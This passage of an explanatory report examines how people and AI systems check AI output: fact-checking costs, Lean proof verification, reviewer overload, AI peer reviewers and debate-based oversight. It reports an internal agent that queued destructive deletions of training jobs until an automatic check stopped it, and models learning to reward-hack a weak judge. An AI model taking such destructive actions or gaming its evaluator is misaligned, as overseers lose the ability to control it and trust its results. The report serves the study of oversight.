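| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The writing cost is what the model's provider charged. Huang and colleagues estimated the checking cost from the agent's activity, counting 2.5 cents for each web search plus a charge for the agent's reading and writing, based on the length of its transcripts. The agent ran between four and five searches per article, which made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. Without the search fees, checking would still have cost more than four times as much as writing.

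The ratios vary mainly because writing costs differ 33-fold between the cheapest and the most expensive model, while checking costs differ by a factor of only 1.4. A ratio of 169 therefore doesn't mean that Grok's articles were far harder to check than Gemini's. The ratio will rise as models get cheaper, unless checking gets cheaper at the same rate.

The figures leave out human labour. If a journalist paid $30 an hour spent an hour checking each article, checking would cost about 2,000 times as much as writing. The agent's 18-cent checks were also sometimes inconclusive, because it could search only public web pages and couldn't settle claims that required an expert or private records.

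On the other hand, checking a thousand articles this way would cost about $180, which many newsrooms could afford. Also, the cent and a half is the cost of a fabricated article. An honest report of a council meeting costs more, because somebody has to attend.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Checking should be easiest in mathematics, since a proof contains everything needed to judge it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems, all produced by a model it had not released. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

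OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs and correct statements, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026).

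Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors that somebody found within a day. A specialist has to follow every step of a written proof, which can take weeks. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published in February with the company's attempts at ten other research problems, describes the correctness of such proofs as "hard to establish without expert review".

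About 45% of the 722 papers came with code for Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The three withdrawn papers did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean.

### What does Lean check?

To use Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this in *Lean* as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. Mathematicians need to trust only the kernel, whether the proof came from a professor or an unreliable language model.

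This matters most when correct proofs are rare. Suppose the model wrote one proof for each of the 4,000 problems, and 372 were correct. A referee who accepted 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the faulty ones would pass 335 correct proofs and 363 faulty ones, so more than half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If the kernel works properly, it will accept none of the faulty ones. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore treat AI systems that prove theorems in Lean as having nearly perfect verification.

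The kernel is also software and can have bugs, several of which AI agents helped to expose in the summer of 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean would include four additional checkers, written separately or in other languages so that they are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method is sound, and can check Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds. In November mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

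Some certificates take a powerful computer to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it. He could check it only after Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But computers are much easier to find than specialists who can spend weeks checking a proof.

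### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one the author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance but is false, because it is about natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

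That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true for a trivial reason is more dangerous. If an author typed conditions that no number can meet, such as n being both above 3 and below 3, Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think the proof settled the original question.

An expert can read a short statement in a minute, but some statements depend on many definitions. In November 2026, stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that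 the definitions are right, since a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

People also have to check that the code and the paper are about the same theorem. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily think it did.

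No program can decide whether a result matters. According to 金融界, one group of mathematicians complained that nobody had asked for the 722 papers and called their release a display of power. Even if every proof is correct, specialists still have to find out which results are useful and explain them to others. Lean doesn't reduce the number of correct results they have to sort through.

### Asking for a certificate

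Checking takes little work when the checker can require a certificate from the producer and refuse items that lack one, as Christiano's buyer refuses a program that might never stop. The certificate must also cover what the checker cares about. Lean (2026) describes an AI system that translated the file-compression library zlib into Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. That proof gives a far stronger guarantee than any number of tests. But a program that left every file at its original size could have the same property, so a user who wants smaller files has to check that separately.

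Demanding certificates in mathematics used to be impractical, because writing a proof in Lean took much longer than writing it in English. AI has changed that. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. A journal could therefore ask for Lean proofs and exclude fewer authors than it would have in 2024. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warn that a rush to translate all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage if people do it badly.

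Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Attaching data to a study or a recording to a news article makes some claims easier to check, but nobody can attach a proof that a research plan will succeed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

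Verifier's law would explain such a gap, because developers can train a model far more easily on tasks that a computer can score. But open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and messier, and a model might struggle with them for that reason alone. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. If the agents' papers improve quickly even though no computer can score them, Wei's explanation will look weaker.

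## What happens when people must oversee more AI output than they can read?

A company where AI agents write most of the software has some of the same problems as the curl project. Each item takes little effort to produce and looks competent whether or not it is, and a few people with limited time have to decide what to accept. Even if every item is correct, they still have to decide what to do with it.

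### How AI output differs from spam and fakes

People who oversee AI usually asked for its output. Unlike a mail provider, which can't tell spammers to slow down, a manager can run fewer agents, ask for shorter reports or require tests with every piece of code. This should make excess output easier to control than spam. But the manager also wants the work finished, and so has a reason not to check it too closely.

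An AI developer can also change and inspect the system producing the output. When curl banned a reporter, that person could return under a new name, but a developer can retrain a model that keeps citing functions that don't exist. The developer can also study the model's inner workings and the record of what it did. Most customers can't do this themselves and depend on the developer.

One model may do the work of thousands of people, so its mistakes repeat. If a model prepares a million tax returns and mishandles a deduction that appears in 1% of them, it makes the same mistake 10,000 times. Anyone who notices the mistake can search for all the other cases at once, much as a mail provider removes copies of a spam message. But a reviewer who doesn't know the tax rule will approve every faulty return.

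Some AI output also takes effect before anyone reviews it. An agent can delete files in a second, whereas a spam message does little harm until someone reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to shut down processes across its computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automatic check stopped the agent, but a person reading the log the next morning would have been too late to prevent the damage.

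### Catalini, Hui and Wu's two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the economy as a race between the cost of automating a task and the cost of checking the result. An employer automates a task when AI can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most that the task can bear. In the simplest version of the model:

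cost of automating = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost of checking = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ checker's experience

Suppose a person would earn $100 for each of four tasks, and the employer will spend up to $40 on checking. These two limits create four zones.

| Task | Cost with AI | Cost of checking | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that has good tests | $2 | $25 | Safe industrial: automated and checked |
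| Forecasting sales in five years | $2 | $200 | Runaway risk: automated, too expensive to check |
| Repairing a pipe | $500 | $5 | Human artisan: done by a person, cheap to check |
| Coaching a new manager | $500 | $300 | Pure tacit: done by a person, too expensive to check |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. Here both shares are 50%, so the gap is zero, yet a quarter of the tasks run unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be misleading and that the danger comes from the runaway-risk zone. Employers still have a reason to use AI there because some of the harm from bad output falls on other people.

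If computing power grows tenfold, AI can repair the pipe and coach the manager for $50 each. All four tasks are then automated, but people can still afford to check only two, so the gap is 50%.

The model also predicts that checking will get more expensive. People become experts partly by doing routine work, which AI takes over first. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version, experience in the long run is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If AI takes half of the routine work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost of every check doubles. Checking the code then costs $50, which is over the budget, so only the pipe is still worth checking.

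Some evidence supports the first step. Cao cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that in occupations exposed to AI, employment of early-career workers fell by 16% relative to others, while employment of experienced workers held steady. This doesn't prove there will be a shortage of experts later, and employers may have had other reasons to hire less. People who keep their jobs may also learn less. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI became worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code, and on average weren't significantly faster.

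### Can human checking get cheaper?

Biology limits how many hours people can concentrate, but the number of items they can check in an hour depends on tools such as spam filters and Lean. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the model, therefore goes too far in stating that the time a person needs to check AI's work is "fixed by biology". Catalini and colleagues themselves expect better monitoring tools to make checking cheaper, and hope that AI can train experts faster through simulated practice.

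Their formula also counts waiting as a cost, because the checker stays responsible until the outcome is known. But waiting takes no attention, and comparing a five-year forecast with actual sales takes a few minutes once the five years are over. An employer that relies on the forecast in the meantime runs a risk, but more reviewers wouldn't reduce that risk much.

The harder question is whether checking can get cheaper as fast as output grows. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, works this out for fields such as patent examination, where no mechanical test can settle whether an item is good. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the work delays it by just 11.4 years. Keeping up takes either a steady series of improvements or one that saves more as volume rises, as the removal of duplicate spam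 does. Most AI output has no such remedy yet, so the model is a reasonable description of the present even if its assumption is wrong as a law of nature. (Achim's model of peer review makes a similar assumption.)

### What do reviewers miss?

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Expertise gave only partial protection, as very experienced radiologists still fell from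 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and users would probably lose trust in a real product over time if it were wrong so often.

Other medical studies suggest that the bias gets worse as checking gets harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to an AI system when its output is hard to confirm independently. Showing them the system's reasoning doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more.

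A second problem, which arises even without AI advice, is that people who rarely find what they are looking for give up the search sooner and miss more of it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, roughly as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

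This makes accurate AI systems harder to supervise, though it doesn't make them worse. If the same miss rates applied to AI output, reviewers checking 1,000 items would miss 35 of 500 bad ones when half were bad, and three of 10 when 1% were. If the volume of output also grew about twelvefold, they would miss as many bad items as before. These numbers are only an illustration, because reading code or a legal brief is very different from searching an image.

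### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic, but they rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they were evidently willing to disagree with it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the high approval rate to "approval fatigue".

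Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would have approved them too, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. A better test is whether people stop a command they should stop. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

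The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so people at work may be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change it wanted. In August 2026 it began to replace most permission requests with an automatic check, which had blocked 89% of the same commands. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

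### Code review under load

Software teams usually have a colleague review each proposed code change, or pull request, before they accept it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

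Combining the shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to the reviewers' work.

| Per 100 changes at the start | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| No written comment from a reviewer | 61 | 245 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number that passed without a comment quadrupled. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

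Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. The number of human review comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its earlier level for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with signs of it. Multiplying the two suggests that total comments rose by no more than about 30% while the amount of code nearly tripled, as one would expect if reviewers' attention were limited. Cleaner code might also need fewer comments, but that wouldn't explain why fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts submitting hundreds a quarter were reviewed at all.

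Whether the software got worse is less clear. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to acceptance. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out some decline, because their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. An earlier study of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor found a lasting trade-off between speed and quality, but a controlled experiment found that code written with AI was no harder for other developers to build on.

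### Recognizing nominal oversight

Oversight becomes nominal when people keep approving items they no longer check properly. Naito argues that this happens when the total time needed to check the items consistently exceeds the time reviewers have. The problem is hard for outsiders to notice because reviewers still sign off on schedule.

One sign that reviewers aren't really checking is that their approval rate stays the same when the error rate changes. Suppose 1% of items are bad in March and 10% in April. A reviewer who catches every bad item and approves the rest will approve 99% in March and 90% in April, and one who catches half will approve 99.5% and 95%. A reviewer who approves 97% in both months is probably not responding to the errors. Another sign is that a 2,000-line change takes no longer to approve than a 20-line one.

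The number of errors that reviewers report is a poor guide to how many they miss. A team that receives 1,000 items with 50 errors and catches 80% of the errors reports 40 and misses ten. If a year later it receives 3,000 items with 150 errors but catches only 20%, it reports 30, so the work seems to have improved even though the team missed 120.

An organization can get a more accurate figure by planting known errors, as happened to Anthropic's testers without their knowledge, or by having someone recheck a sample. Bodkin and colleagues propose a different test, the comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If nobody could explain it, the organization would have to stop releasing anything that depends on it until somebody could. No leading AI company has tried this. The audit would test whether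 people understand what they approved, but someone can understand a program well and still miss a bug.

Employers can also make oversight nominal through the way they reward reviewers. *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, points out that reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will tend to rubber-stamp. If something then goes wrong, the reviewer's name is on the approval. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't really control.

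### What does Article 14 require?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

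These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on August 2, 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the law, including hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Most systems already on the market by the date that applies to them will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

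The main criticism is that the law requires a human overseer but doesn't ensure that the overseer has time to judge. A bank employee who had to confirm 400 loan decisions in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. Even with excellent training, a clear display and a working stop button, the employee may still be unable to read the files. Naito objects that Article 14 is written as if reviewers can examine what they approve, however much there is. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

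The law partly addresses overseers' working conditions. Article 26 requires the organization using a system to give its overseers the "necessary support", and Article 14 requires oversight to match the risks. A regulator could interpret these requirements as covering time, but neither article limits how many decisions one person may review. They also wouldn't help with most of the code discussed above, because they apply only to high-risk systems and a general coding assistant is unlikely to count as one.

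### Was everything ever read?

Some people think the worry is overdone, because nobody read everything before AI either. Newspaper editors don't check every fact, and managers don't read every email their staff send. Even before the surge at He and colleagues' company, reviewers left no written comment on about three in five code changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that reviewers' attention has always been limited, and that review also serves to train newcomers and keep a team informed. A fall in comments therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are missing more defects.

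Most output is also low-stakes. Nobody needs to examine each draft of a meeting summary, and someone will soon notice a wrong colour on a web page. People can save their attention for what matters, as Claude Code's users seem to have done when they approved commands readily but rejected many plans. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets agents write all his code without approving each step, but personally checks the reviews they draft for colleagues' work.

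This argument is good when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. According to the Deloitte-HKU note, important errors eventually surface through rework, client complaints or failed audits. But by then an agent may already have published a customer's data, or a model may have made the same subtle mistake in 10,000 tax returns. Naito adds that where errors can be severe, the number of serious failures is what counts, and that number can rise even as AI becomes more accurate than people.

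The comparison with human work also leaves out how well the person submitting the code understands it. When a reviewer skipped a colleague's code in 2020, the colleague had at least written it and could usually explain it. The person who submits an AI agent's code may not have read it either. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

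## Can AI systems check the output of AI systems?

AI can read as fast as it writes, so the obvious way to check more of its output is to use other AI systems. When models get cheaper, so do both producing and checking content. People already trust automatic checks such as spam filters, and Claude Code's automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

AAAI, a large AI conference, used an AI system to review its 2026 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. If a human review takes three hours, writing that many would take almost 69,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

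### Three jobs for a checker

An AI checker can look for specific errors, decide which items people should read first, or give the final verdict. Mistakes do more harm in some of these jobs than in others.

Suppose an AI checker misses 30% of errors and a human reviewer working alone misses half. If the checker only ranks items for review, the reviewer still reads everything, so a bad ranking just causes a delay. But if the reviewer never reaches the end of the list, the ranking determines which items go unchecked. If the checker instead points out errors to a reviewer who reads as carefully as before, and the two miss errors independently, together they miss 15%. If the checker decides alone, 30% of errors get through.

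The second arrangement works only if the reviewer keeps checking carefully. A reviewer who trusts the checker and overlooks 90% of what it missed brings the total missed to 27%, hardly better than having no reviewer. In a small example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a paper with the help of the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but they fit the expectation that people who rely on the same critique will agree more.

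AAAI kept the verdict for people. Its AI reviews carried a clear label and no score, and they replaced no human reviewers.

### How accurate are AI checkers?

To test a checker, researchers usually plant errors in real papers and count how many it finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers, ranging from typos to citations that reverse what the source found. They tested twelve AI reviewers, including their own, Skepthical. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker for papers about AI on 90 planted errors.

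*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) built 1,800 tests by tracing bugs that people had found and fixed back to the code changes that introduced them. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models' comments on 350 code changes with the issues that human reviewers had raised.

| Checker | Known errors caught | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, astrophysics papers | 71% | Planted errors |
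| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, machine-learning papers | 81% | Planted errors |
| AAAI's system, AI papers | 64% | Planted errors |
| Checker in *To Err Is Human*, AI papers | 60% | Planted errors |
| Best code reviewer, first five comments | 80% | Bugs people found before accepting the change |
| Same code reviewer | 64% | Bugs people found afterwards |
| Kumar's eight models, shown only the changed lines | 15–31% | Issues human reviewers raised |

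Kumar used a different standard, so the last three rows don't show that code checkers improved fourfold within a year. A human reviewer may raise questions of style or design that no test for bugs would include. The drop from 80% to 64% is more informative because it shows that bugs people had missed before accepting the change were also harder for the AI to find, and a second checker would be most useful for those bugs.

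A checker can also report errors that aren't there. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their reviewers on clean copies of the papers, and for most systems fewer than 10% of the reports were clearly wrong. Reports of mathematical errors were much less reliable, with 30% wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. In *To Err Is Human*, people examined 316 reported errors in published papers and confirmed 263, so 17% of the reports were wrong. They considered only 86 of the confirmed errors substantive, so a reader would have to go through nearly four reports for each substantive error.

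These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Claude Code's score rose from 29% to 61% when it received detailed instructions. It could have looked up the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which has to look them up, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%.

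AI checkers are generally weak at catching subtle errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models nearly always noticed when a legal citation named the wrong case. When a citation in a court opinion named the right case but the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest examples. The models often accepted a passage because it was about the same topic.

### Are planted errors a fair test?

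In the two largest tests on papers, AI systems planted the errors and also judged whether each review had found them. A member of Zubeldia's team checked 132 of these judgments, all on a single paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the AI systems had given the reviews too much credit, so the published scores may be slightly high.

A bigger worry is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on code review with a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many faults a model finds with how many of its complaints are right. The score was 0.847 on artificial faults and 0.066 on real code changes. The scoring may explain some of that gap, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in real work, and a correct complaint about an unlisted fault can count as a false alarm. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) used errors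 that authors had admitted or that had led to retractions, and warns that even these lists may be incomplete.

Planted errors also can't show whether a checker can tell which problems matter. AAAI's system caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. An earlier stage of the system had caught 53% of the significance errors, but the final review omitted some of them. Respondents to the conference's survey rated the AI reviews above human ones for spotting technical errors, but also found them more likely to overemphasize minor issues. 54% considered the AI reviews useful and 20% did not, though people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

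Even experts' assessments of AI reviews can be unreliable. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One praised the technical judgment in the AI reviews but thought human reviewers made points that come only from years of experience. For several criticisms, a scientist commented that they were not an expert in the method but that the criticism "seems reasonable". An author may have to redo an analysis to answer such a criticism, even though nobody has checked it.

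### When checkers make the same mistakes

A second checker helps less if it misses the same faults as the first. If each misses a share m of faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 between two checkers' misses means that the misses are independent, and 1 means that the checkers always miss the same faults. If each checker misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, adding the second checker then reduces the number missed from 100 to 55, rather than to the 10 expected if the misses were independent.

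*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of AI judges picking the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small, freely available models had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the standard formula for correlated votes they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT, Claude and Grok models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

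Some of that may come from mistakes in the answer key, since three good judges would all disagree with a wrong label. But the practical effect showed up on a second set of questions, about safety, where the three models averaged 71% individually and only 68% by majority vote.

Buying a second checker from another company may not help much. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading and small models was only 0.07, but the small models made many more mistakes. As a result, a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time on the first set of questions, slightly less often than a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%).

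Using a different method looks more promising. Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions both use Claude Opus 4.7, but Skepthical also uses other companies' models and always runs certain checks. On numerical and citation errors, the correlation between what the two found was only about 0.04. They caught 80% and 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, so together they should catch about 98%. That estimate rests on 45 errors, but *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found limited overlap. Only 32% of the planted errors caught by at least one of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of smaller models were caught by all three.

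On the other hand, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, and found that both went wrong in the same places. The results may differ because judges grading the same short text all see the same evidence, while checkers searching a long paper can look at different parts of it.

### Do AI judges favour models like themselves?

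*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Shared errors are enough to cause this, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested their three judges, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for favouritism and found no sign of it. The judges only had to decide whether a review mentioned an error that the researchers had already described. A judge that is given the answer relies less on its own assessment of what is correct, which may explain the different result. The test also couldn't detect a preference that all three judges shared.

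### Critiques and debate

The methods described so far need a checker that can find the faults itself. Scalable oversight tries to let people supervise AI work that they couldn't check unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. In the simplest version, one system produces an answer, a second writes a critique, and a judge decides. This relies on Christiano's claim that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The hope is that the system defending the true answer can expose the other's mistakes. Many experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person.

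*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the strong model defended its answer to the same judge without a critic. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairs.

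In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests a quick test before relying on a critic, which is to measure whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does.

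People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than weaker AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Using panels of AI judges did not significantly help.

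The human result is encouraging but modest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and people started below that because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. After the debate, they still chose the wrong statement more than four times in ten. Combining several people's votes, giving some more weight than others, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

Debate can also help to train a model. A model trained on a weaker judge's scores gradually learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with and without a critic to advise the judge. The critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. Without it, both the judge and the model's answers became steadily less accurate. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the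 critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program scored the answers against the correct ones. The researchers had to limit the length of critiques, because otherwise the critic won almost every time, whether or not it was right.

The best format may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two systems work through their disagreement together instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average and worsened stronger judges' results by about 3%.

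### What if the producer is much more capable?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for each one it loses. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to catch or judge the other. They then used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

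| Game | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
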